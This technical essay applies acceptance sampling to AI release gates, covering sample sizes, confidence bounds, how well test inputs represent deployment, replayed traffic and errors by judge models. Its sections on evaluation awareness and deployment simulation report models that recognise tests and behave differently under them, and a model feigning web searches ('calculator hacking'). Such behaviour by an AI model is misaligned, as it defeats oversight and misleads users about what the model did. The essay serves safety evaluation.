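Many published safety results are in effect zero-failure tests, although nobody designed them as sampling plans. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model with a harmful-output rate of 0.1% would produce a clean result on a test of that size 59.4% of the time, and treats this as a high rate of false certification. If 0.1% is the acceptable rate, as it is here, the test would wrongly fail a good model 40.6% of the time. Whether 59.4% is too high or too low therefore depends on whether 0.1% is acceptable.

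### How the sample size grows

Under the Poisson approximation, the two risks depend on n only through the expected counts n × p1 and n × p2. If a laboratory divides both rates by ten and multiplies n by ten, the expected counts stay the same, and so do the risks and the acceptance number. A gate with an acceptable rate of 0.01% and a rejectable rate of 0.05% therefore needs about 19,000 trials and still allows four harmful outputs. At a fixed ratio p2/p1, the sample size is inversely proportional to the rates, and it becomes impractically large for rates below about one in ten thousand. A later section covers the alternatives.

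The ratio alone determines c. *Acceptance Sampling*, a set of teaching notes, reproduces a table that F. E. Grubbs published in 1949 for a 5% producer's risk and a 10% consumer's risk. For each c, the table gives the smallest ratio at which a plan can meet both risks: 45.1 for c = 0, 10.96 for c = 1, 6.50 for c = 2 and 4.89 for c = 3. The running example has a ratio of 5, so with a 10% consumer's risk it would need c = 3. For c = 3, the table also gives the two expected counts, 1.366 and 6.68. Dividing each by its rate puts n between 1,336 and 1,366, close to the roughly 1,350 that Rangarajan and colleagues report for the same two rates.

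The sample size n depends on the ratio of the two rates as well as the absolute gap between them. A gap of 0.4 percentage points needs about 1,830 trials if the rates are 0.1% and 0.5%, but far more if they are 5% and 5.4%.

The sample size rises steeply as the ratio approaches 1. In the table below, the acceptable rate is fixed at 0.1% and both risks at 5%, while the rejectable rate falls towards 0.1%.

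| Rejectable rate (p2) | Ratio p2/p1 | c | Smallest n (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 630 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 4 | 1,830 |
| 0.3% | 3 | 9 | 5,230 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 22 | 15,700 |
| 0.15% | 1.5 | 66 | 54,000 |

There is a simple reason for this. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the expected count. For both risks to be 5%, the square roots of the two expected counts must be about 3.29 standard deviations apart, or 1.645. This gives

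n ≈ 2.71 ÷ (√p2 − √p1)²

For the running example, the formula gives 1,771 trials, slightly below the true minimum of 1,829. For a ratio of 1.5 between the two rates, it gives about 53,600. When the rates are close, halving the gap between them quadruples the number of trials.

In a factory example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, with a lot of 500 items and an acceptable rate of 5%, lowering the rejectable rate from 15% to 8% raises the sample from 51 items to 226. An AI laboratory that wants to be sure its new model is no more than slightly worse than an acceptable one therefore needs a very large test. If it can run only 2,000 trials, the result will depend largely on chance over a wide range of harmful-output rates.

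### Why lot size and AQL tables are no help

Testing a fixed share of every lot, which people often assume is right, makes small lots more likely to pass than large lots of the same quality. A supplier could therefore get bad goods accepted more often by sending them in smaller lots. *Statistical Quality Control* gives an example in which 4% of the items in a lot are defective, and an inspector tests a tenth of the lot and allows no defects. A lot of 50 passes 81% of the time, a lot of 200 passes 42% of the time, and a lot of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time.

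A sample of fixed size gives almost the same protection whatever the size of the lot. With a sample of 20 and no defects allowed, a lot with 5% defective items passes 35.5% of the time if it contains 1,000 items and 35.8% of the time if it is infinitely large. Likewise, the running plan's 1,900 trials give the same protection whether the model later holds ten million conversations or ten billion.

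The military and ISO tables start from lot size. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, the user picks an AQL and an inspection level, then looks up the lot size in a table to find a code letter for the sample size. A laboratory has no lot size to enter, and an arbitrary one could greatly change the consumer's risk, which the AQL doesn't fix. At an AQL of 0.1%, the smallest single sample in the 1989 military tables is 125 with no defects allowed, and one of the largest is 2,000 with five allowed. A model with a harmful-output rate of 0.5% would pass the first plan 53% of the time and the second 6.7% of the time.

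The Department of Defense's 1989 edition of the standard warns that the AQL alone does not determine the chance of accepting an individual lot. It tells anyone inspecting an isolated lot to consult the OC curves, and provides tables of the defect rate at which each plan accepts a lot 10% or 5% of the time. It also rules out using the plans for AQLs below 0.01%.

*Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) is more critical of the ISO plans. It finds that when a lot of 1,200 only just passes, the probability that its true quality is worse than the AQL can be close to 1. This criticism is partly a matter of definition, since the calculation counts any lot even slightly worse than the AQL as bad, and the tables were never meant to reject such lots reliably. But a laboratory that announced "we tested to an AQL of 0.1%" would tell the public very little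 about how bad a model could be and still pass.

### The gate as a confidence bound

AI evaluators report a confidence interval more often than a pass or fail, but the two are closely related. The Clopper-Pearson method, which dates from 1934, gives an upper limit on the harmful-output rate p. If a laboratory sees x harmful outputs in n trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing x or fewer is exactly 5%.

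For 1,900 trials, the limits are:

| Harmful outputs observed | Upper 95% limit on the rate | Result under (1,900, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | Pass |
| 1 | 0.25% | Pass |
| 2 | 0.33% | Pass |
| 3 | 0.41% | Pass |
| 4 | 0.48% | Pass |
| 5 | 0.55% | Fail |

The model passes exactly when the upper confidence limit on its harmful-output rate is below the rejectable rate of 0.5%. The two tests agree because both depend on whether a model at 0.5% would have less than a 5% chance of producing so few harmful outputs. A laboratory can therefore state its gate as either an acceptance number or an upper limit. It should publish the count and the limit along with the decision, because a model that passes with no harmful outputs has a much lower limit than one that passes with four.

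The confidence limit controls only the consumer's risk. A laboratory could test 598 outputs and require a limit below 0.5% without noticing that this would fail nearly half of all models at the acceptable rate. *KinyaMed* (2026), a medical evaluation, avoids this by accounting for both the consumer's and the producer's risk. It aims to show that fewer than 1% of critical cases are classed as routine, using a two-sided 95% interval, with at least an 80% chance of succeeding. If no errors occurred, 368 cases would be enough. But it needs 720 cases if the true error rate is 0.2%, and 2,470 if the rate is 0.5%. The 720-case and 2,470-case designs are in effect sampling plans with acceptance numbers of 2 and 15, a consumer's risk of 2.5%, and a producer's risk of at most 20%.

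A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its upper end is higher than the one-sided limit. Under the running plan, four harmful outputs would give an upper end of 0.54%, and the model would fail. The laboratory has to say before the test which kind of interval it will use, since using the two-sided interval lowers c from 4 to 3.

The gate also has to use the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method. The usual shortcut adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate, assuming that the count follows a bell curve. With five harmful outputs in 1,900, this gives an upper limit of 0.46% and the model passes, but the consumer's risk with this shortcut is 8.8%, above the 5% limit. With no harmful outputs, the shortcut gives an absurd upper limit of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the bell-curve method for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For rare harms,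 even thousands of trials may not be enough, because the method's accuracy depends on the number of harmful outputs. The paper also notes that Clopper-Pearson intervals are often wider than they need to be. The extra width is acceptable for a release gate because the exact method's guarantee holds at every rate.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the method gives a lower limit of zero when a test finds no harmful outputs. This matters for proving that a model is dangerous, but it doesn't affect a release gate, which depends only on the upper limit.

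The 95% describes how often the method works over many tests. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* cautions that it is not the probability that this particular system's rate is below the limit. The limit also does not hold if the laboratory stops testing when the results look good, so the sample size has to be fixed in advance unless the laboratory uses a sequential plan designed for early stopping.

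## Choosing the inputs to test on

A plan's two risks hold only for inputs like those in the test. To conclude anything about users from 1,900 benchmark prompts, a laboratory has to assume a specific relationship between the benchmark and users' prompts. That assumption cannot come from the binomial calculation, and it is often the weakest part of the argument for a release.

### Why a pass covers only the source

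Test inputs come from a source Q, and inputs in deployment come from a source P. Kaur argues that a clean result on Q puts no limit on the rate of harmful outputs in P. If all of a model's harmful outputs come from one kind of input, which makes up almost none of Q and almost all of P, the model can pass any test on Q and still produce harmful outputs in nearly every conversation after release. For example, if a model writes fraudulent messages only late in long conversations, a benchmark of single prompts would not reveal this even with a million trials.

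A usable guarantee needs a limit on how far the two sources differ. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in deployment as in the test source, then

rate in deployment ≤ k × rate in the test source

provided the model treats a given input the same way in both settings. Each kind of input contributes its share of the total multiplied by its chance of producing harm, and moving from Q to P multiplies each share by at most k. With k = 2, the laboratory would have to show a rate below 0.25% in the test to guarantee one below 0.5% in deployment. If the source leaves out some kind of input altogether, k is infinite and there is no guarantee.

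Ignoring this factor can make a plan much more likely to pass a model it should reject. If the source understates the true rate by a factor of two, a model at the rejectable rate of 0.5% produces harmful outputs in only 0.25% of trials. The running plan (1,900, 4) then passes it about 49% of the time instead of 4%.

| Factor by which the source understates the rate | Rate in the test | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
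|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 0.50% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 0.33% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.17% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 99.7% |

A larger n does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong rate more precise. With 19,000 trials, the laboratory could allow 78 harmful outputs and still calculate a consumer's risk below 5%. The same bad model would produce about 48 and pass almost every time.

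A laboratory can allow for a source of inputs that understates the harmful-output rate by designing the plan for a stricter rejectable rate. If it knew that the source halved every model's measured rate, it could halve both the acceptable and rejectable rates in the design and run about 3,660 trials, still allowing four harmful outputs. Usually it will know only that the source might understate the rate by up to a factor of two. It then has to keep the acceptable rate at 0.1% and lower the rejectable rate to 0.25%, which takes about 8,300 trials with 13 harmful outputs allowed.

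Test inputs that overstate the harmful-output rate hurt the producer. If they double the measured rate, a model at the acceptable rate fails the plan in our running example a third of the time.

### What each kind of source measures

| Input source | What a pass covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Prompts like those in the benchmark | Narrow, and developers can train on it |
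| Written or synthetic prompts | Situations the writers thought of | Models easily recognise them as tests |
| Prompts that made earlier models fail | Known weaknesses | Rates bear no fixed relation to ordinary use |
| Replayed user traffic | Recent use by the users included | Only the developer has the data |
| Public chat logs | Past use by volunteers | Old, and short of long or tool-using tasks |

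Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from the public chat collection LMSYS-Chat-1M to measure how far public benchmarks are from ordinary use. Benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The average similarities were 0.18 against 0.057 using word frequencies, and 0.19 against 0.055 using a neural network's numerical representation of each sentence. On two further measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so using both would not bring a laboratory much closer to real use.

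These figures confirm that the benchmarks are narrow, but prompts on any single theme would resemble each other more than they resemble general chat, and textual similarity does not measure how much the harmful-output rates differ. The logs also represent only ordinary use. Kaur points out that a benchmark could be far from ordinary use and close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to check this, and would rather see the field build one than enlarge the existing benchmarks.

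Written prompts let a laboratory test situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real traffic. But the prompts are not a random sample of any population, so the laboratory cannot convert the failure rate on 500 written prompts about nerve agents into a rate among users.

Prompts that made earlier models fail look more representative than they are because they come from real use. OpenAI calls its set of them challenging prompts, and notes in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. The size of the difference can be calculated from the GPT-5.4 figures in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The model produced disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of the challenging prompts and in 0.11% of its responses to real users, a ratio of about 60. For graphic violence,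 the ratio was over 1,200. For extremism, the model failed on none of the challenging prompts but did fail in real traffic, so no single conversion factor could turn one set of rates into the other.

The acceptable and rejectable rates therefore apply only to the source of prompts they were set for. For sexual content, the running plan would pass GPT-5.4 about 94% of the time on real traffic and essentially never on challenging prompts. A laboratory that wants to gate releases on challenging prompts has to set separate rates for them.

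A set of prompts on which old models failed also favours new models over old ones, because it lacks the prompts on which only a new model would fail. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects earlier models to do worse on a set of attacks designed to break those models.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to approximate future use is to give the candidate model what users have recently asked its predecessor. OpenAI's version of this is called deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues describe it in five steps:

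1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations. Keep everything before each message and discard everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the new responses automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each category of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
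5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare the results.

The last step makes the method especially useful for a release gate because it tests the assumption linking the source to deployment, which other methods do not examine.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hate and self-harm to lying about the results of tools. The forecasts for the first three models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the real rates.

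The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them, and the challenging prompts got it right for seven. This comparison slightly overstates the simulation's advantage, because three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism. In that category they produced no failures in any model, so they predicted no change, and the real rates were never more than 5 in 100,000. Over all 27 changes, including the smaller ones, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

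Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The results did not support the researchers' first registered hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases in which a laboratory most needs a test. The second hypothesis, that the simulation would beat the challenging prompts, has a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers do not count this result as confirmatory because they had to correct an error after seeing the outcomes.

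The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have been much more accurate.

Underestimates are the dangerous errors for the consumer's risk, and they were more common than overestimates. In five of the 20 categories, GPT-5.4's real rate was more than twice the forecast, while no forecast was more than about 1.5 times the real rate. Replayed traffic is probably the best available source of inputs for ordinary use, but a laboratory that uses it should allow for a real rate at least twice the forecast.

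To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The users' messages were the same, so apart from sampling noise, any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment explained most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the live product's, which they have since fixed. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Even so, rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, which suggests using the most recent conversations.

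By July 2026, the simulated environment seemed more realistic. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations, the median errors were 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. But this check tests only the environment, and OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates because it had since changed the simulation. The evidence that the method accurately predicts unseen outcomes therefore still comes largely from one model.

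### What replayed traffic leaves out

Williams and colleagues excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They also excluded temporary chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. A laboratory that used the same source would have no direct evidence of how its model responds to these inputs, and would have to restrict its claim or test them separately. It would also have no past conversations to replay for an entirely new product, and people may use a much more capable model in ways they never used its predecessor.

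Simulations can also miss rare failures. OpenAI estimates that its simulations cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

The limit is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has thought to look for. The researchers assumed that their search would find any new type that occurred at least ten times in 700,000 responses. This amounts to the sampling plan (700,000, 9), with a rejectable rate of about 0.003% and a consumer's risk of 0.5% for each type. The search found no new type in GPT-5.4's real traffic. The main evidence that the search works is that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common.

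Each trial also covers only one response, in a conversation that an older model helped to write. Users might have replied differently to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and online services that may have changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the tools. To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a judge a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool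 calls and read-only access to online services.

### Using public chat logs instead

Outside auditors cannot normally obtain a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

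These averages hide some large errors. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. To allow for that much error, an auditor who wanted to rule out a rate of 0.5% in deployment would have to rule out a rate of about 0.045% on WildChat. With no harmful outputs allowed, this takes about 6,600 trials, compared with 598 for a rate of 0.5%.

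The errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools. This is unsurprising because about two thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Still, Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its rate in deployment, so old conversations can reveal a new fault.

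Public data also allows comparisons between developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories. But they could check their forecasts only against OpenAI's traffic, and WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others because its conversations were with ChatGPT. An auditor could reasonably use WildChat as a warning system for common chat failures, but it is a poor basis for certifying an agent.

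### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfectly representative set of inputs is not enough if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. This is a variant of Kaur's counterexample in which the harmful outputs all come from situations that look real to the model, and the test contains few such situations.

The size of the effect depends on how often the model recognises a test and how its behaviour then changes. As a worst case, suppose a model at the rejectable rate never produces a harmful output in trials it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10% of trials, its chance of passing the running plan rises from 4% to about 7%. If it recognises half of them, its measured rate falls to 0.25% and its chance of passing rises to about 49%.

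Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2. In one experiment, separate copies of the model read complete transcripts and classified each as a test or real use. They labelled 98.9–100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test will not necessarily think about it unprompted or act on it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures only the ability, because methods for measuring the tendency are still immature. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, in its written reasoning, explicitly considered that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. On this evidence, replaying traffic nearly eliminated the tendency in GPT-5.2.

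Newer models may be more likely to notice that they are being tested. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The simulated tools may be part of the reason, since a judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one only 42.6% of the time. OpenAI also used a broader measure, which counted reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored, and found almost identical rates in the simulation and in real traffic.

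Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra in artificial scenarios. Astra's output expressed awareness of being tested in 41–51% of runs, depending on how much reasoning it used. Because of this awareness and the short time available for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that another outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model for much the same reason.

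It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. In May 2026, Anthropic found that it appeared to have only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8. It can also make behaviour either better or worse, because a model that thinks it is in a toy environment may be more careless than it would be with real users.

One possible remedy is to discard the trials in which the model mentions being tested. OpenAI did this when comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the replayed tasks, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This supports the comparison, but it does not make the remaining trials a sound sample for a gate. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 did not always mention its awareness of being tested, so some of the remaining trials may be affected too. A laboratory that finds widespread awareness should treat a pass as inconclusive and build a more realistic test.

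## Allowing for mistakes by the judge that labels outputs

A gate counts the outputs that its judge flags as harmful, and some of those flags will be wrong. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it flags an output that meets the written definition of harm, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags an output that does not.

A share p of all outputs are harmful, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of these. The remaining 1 − p are harmless, and it flags a fraction FPR of them. Adding the two gives

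flagged rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

Replacing p with the flagged rate in the binomial formula gives a plan's real risks. *Design of generalized fuzzy multiple deferred state (GFMDS) sampling plan for attributes* (2023) makes the same substitution for a factory plan and calls the absence of measurement error one of the "blind assumptions" of acceptance sampling.

### What misses and false flags do to the two risks

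The table applies this to the running plan, 1,900 trials with at most four harmful outputs.

| Judge | Flagged rate at p1 (0.1%) | Flagged rate at p2 (0.5%) | Producer's risk | Consumer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.10% | 0.50% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| TPR 60%, FPR 0% | 0.06% | 0.30% | 0.6% | 33% |
| TPR 90%, FPR 0.5% | 0.59% | 0.95% | 98.7% | 0.008% |

If the judge misses 40% of harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one, a third of bad models pass the gate. The laboratory would see nothing wrong, because good models would also pass more often.

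The judge in the last row labels about 99.5% of outputs correctly, yet the gate fails 99% of models at the acceptable rate. Even a model that never produced a harmful output would fail 96% of the time, because the judge would flag about 9.5 of its 1,900 harmless answers. When nearly all outputs are harmless, even a tiny FPR can produce more false flags than correct ones.

If the laboratory knows the judge's error rates, it can design a plan for the flagged rates. Misses alone are easy to allow for. With a TPR of 60% and no false flags, the flagged rates of good and bad models are both 60% of their true rates. Their ratio stays at 5, so about 3,050 trials with four flags allowed are enough. False flags increase the number of trials much more. For the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5%, the ratio falls to 1.6. The search then gives about 6,440 trials with at most 48 flags, three and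 a half times as many trials as with a perfect judge.

That larger plan is also very sensitive to errors in the assumed FPR, because about 32 of the 38 flags expected for a good model would be false. If the true FPR were 0.3% instead of 0.5%, a model at the rejectable rate would pass 53% of the time. If it were 0.7%, a model at the acceptable rate would fail 62% of the time. Measuring an FPR of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 human-labelled harmless outputs, ten times the size of the original test.

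### How safety judges err in practice

In practice, a judge rarely has a single pair of error rates that a laboratory could look up. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated safety judges with human labels on attacks against four open-weight models. Human labellers rated only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful to be so (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful). On a balanced subset, the four judges did little better than chance, and averaging their scores did not help much.

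This is strong evidence that flags can be mostly wrong under attack. It is weaker evidence about judges in general, because one judge had already flagged every output in the study, so other judges were likely to mislabel them. The study also doesn't estimate how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it passed.

In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for audio models, annotators who could not see the judge's labels checked 500 outputs and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 43 as harmful and missed three harmful ones. All 43 were refusals that went on to explain the danger or suggest a legitimate alternative. A very cautious model might therefore fail a release gate because it explains its refusals.

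How often a judge misses unsafe answers depends on the form of the answer as well as its subject. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language safety tests, found that all seven of its judges missed most unsafe answers to prompts that used acrostics. One also flagged nearly all the safe answers to several role-play prompts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are better at spotting explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge that works well for one harm class therefore needs separate checks before it labels another.

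The judge's error rates also change with the model under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that TPR − FPR for a judge marking biology answers was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Applying one model's calibration to both can reverse which of them appears better. A laboratory that measured its judge's error rates on the previous release should therefore measure them again on the candidate.

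### Testing with a calibrated judge

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a judge's error rates from outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a pass/fail test that limits the chance of certifying a bad model.

Their notation can mislead anyone used to acceptance sampling, where α usually means the producer's risk. In their paper, α is the failure-rate threshold, equivalent to the rejectable rate p2. Their type I error is certifying an unsafe model, so its limit, ζ, is the consumer's risk. Their type II error corresponds to the producer's risk.

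The procedure has four steps:

1. People label a small random sample of the model's outputs, the calibration set.
2. The judge labels the same outputs, which gives estimates of its TPR and FPR.
3. The judge alone labels a much larger sample.
4. The model passes if its flagged rate in the large sample is below a corrected threshold.

With a 5% consumer's risk, the threshold is

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α − 1.645 × √V

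where V adds up three sources of uncertainty:

V = α′(1 − α′)/N + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/h + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/g

Here α′ is the flagged rate expected at the failure threshold, N is the number of outputs that only the judge labels, and h and g are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the calibration set. The first term accounts for random variation in the large sample. The other two account for error in the estimates of TPR and FPR, so a small calibration set makes the test stricter.

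Feng and colleagues' simulations used a threshold of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and 25 of the 100 human-labelled outputs are failures. The expected flagged rate at the threshold is 30%, but the correction lowers the pass mark to 25%. A model then needs a true failure rate of about 18.8% to have an even chance of passing. With the 100 human labels alone, it would need about 17.9%, so the 10,000 judge labels raise the required rate by less than one percentage point. If the laboratory knew the judge's error rates exactly, 24.1% would be low enough, a difference that Feng and colleagues call the "Oracle Gap". In this example, 98% of V comes from the calibration set, so more judge labels would barely help.

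According to the paper's abstract, the test controls the type I error in finite samples, but the theorem gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the error to ζ plus terms of unstated size that shrink as 1/√N, 1/√h and 1/√g. At a harm rate of 0.5%, a calibration set of 1,000 would contain about five harmful outputs, and 1/√5 is 0.45, so the extra term could be far larger than a 5% risk. The authors also warn that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare. The test requires independent samples, a judge with the same error rates in both sets, and separate data for choosing the judge.

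At the high failure rates tested, the method kept the type I error below 5% in 1,000 simulated tests per setting, even when the judge's FPR was at least 70%. With the TPR fixed at 95%, the method was much better than human labels alone at an FPR of 5%, but no better at 50%. Tests on toxic comments, hateful tweets and responses from the chatbot Alpaca-7B gave broadly similar results.

One of their examples shows how a small calibration set can mislead. A classifier of hateful tweets had a true error rate of 41%, against a threshold of 30%. From 25 human labels, the researchers estimated the judge's TPR at 100% and its FPR at 53%. This raised the pass mark to about 46%, and the classifier passed because the judge flagged only 45% of its answers. These estimates could not all have been right, because a judge with an FPR of 53% would flag about 53% of answers even if the classifier never erred.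 Solving the flagged-rate formula for p gives an error rate of −17%. A laboratory should treat an impossible estimate as a reason to collect more human labels before deciding.

### When the judge saves human work

Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for their test to beat the human labels alone. For a model with true failure rate R, it is

(TPR − FPR)² > [α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/R + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − R)] ÷ [R(1 − R)]

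Very few judges could meet this condition in the fraud example, where α is 0.5% and a good model has R = 0.1%. For the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5%, the left side is 0.80 and the right side is 7.2. To meet the condition, a judge that never raised a false flag would need a TPR above 96%, and one that never missed a harm would need an FPR below about 0.1%. These limits are rough because the formula assumes large samples, but an ordinary judge would probably add more uncertainty than it removed.

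*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that avoids estimating TPR and FPR. Suppose a judge flags 0.9% of 10,000 outputs. In a separate random sample of 1,000, the judge flags 1.0% and people find 0.4% harmful. The judge overcounts by 0.6 points in that sample, so the estimated harmful-output rate is 0.9% − 0.6% = 0.3%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor judge widens the resulting interval but doesn't invalidate it, provided the judge was not trained on the same data. *PPI++* (2023), a refinement, adjusts how much weight the judge's labels receive.

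Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance in large samples than correcting for the judge's estimated error rates. They compared the methods on people's preferences between chatbots, using human labels for 10% of the data. A refined version of prediction-powered inference gave 90% intervals 27–30 percentage points wide, compared with 76–96 points for the older error-rate correction. Prediction-powered inference also usually beat Feng and colleagues' test in Feng and colleagues' own experiments, though not the version of the test that assumes the judge's error rates are known exactly.

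But Chen and colleagues simulated only rates between 10% and 90%. At a rate of 0.1%, and for the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5%, their variance formulas give the original method about five times the variance of using the human labels alone. The refined version can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 14%, however many outputs the judge labels. Their intervals also rely on the bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable for rare harms.

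Savings can be hard to obtain even when errors are common. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 pairings of a model and a judge on exam questions. The judge reduced the need for human labels in only six pairings, by about 30% in the best one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the average squared error by up to about 30% by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. This adds some bias, which may be sensible for an estimate but is risky for a gate designed to guarantee a maximum consumer's risk.

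### Having people check the flags

For rare harms, the judge usually works better as a filter. People review every output it flags, and the gate counts only the harms they confirm. If the reviewers are accurate, this removes the false flags and leaves a confirmed rate of TPR × p.

With a TPR of 90%, the confirmed rates for good and bad models are 0.09% and 0.45%, again a factor of 5 apart. The laboratory then needs about 2,030 trials with at most four confirmed harms, instead of 6,440 trials with at most 48 flags. At an FPR of 0.5%, reviewers would read only 12 to 19 flagged outputs. Since false flags now only add reading time, the laboratory can also make the judge more sensitive so that it misses fewer harms. Even if this raised the FPR to 5%, reviewers would have only about 100 outputs to read.

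Reviewers make mistakes too, and if they wrongly marked 0.5% of all harmless outputs as harmful, the original problem would return. They see far fewer harmless outputs if they read only the flagged ones, and a second person can check each output they confirm as harmful. Mixing in some unflagged outputs, without showing which are which, helps stop reviewers from simply agreeing with the judge.

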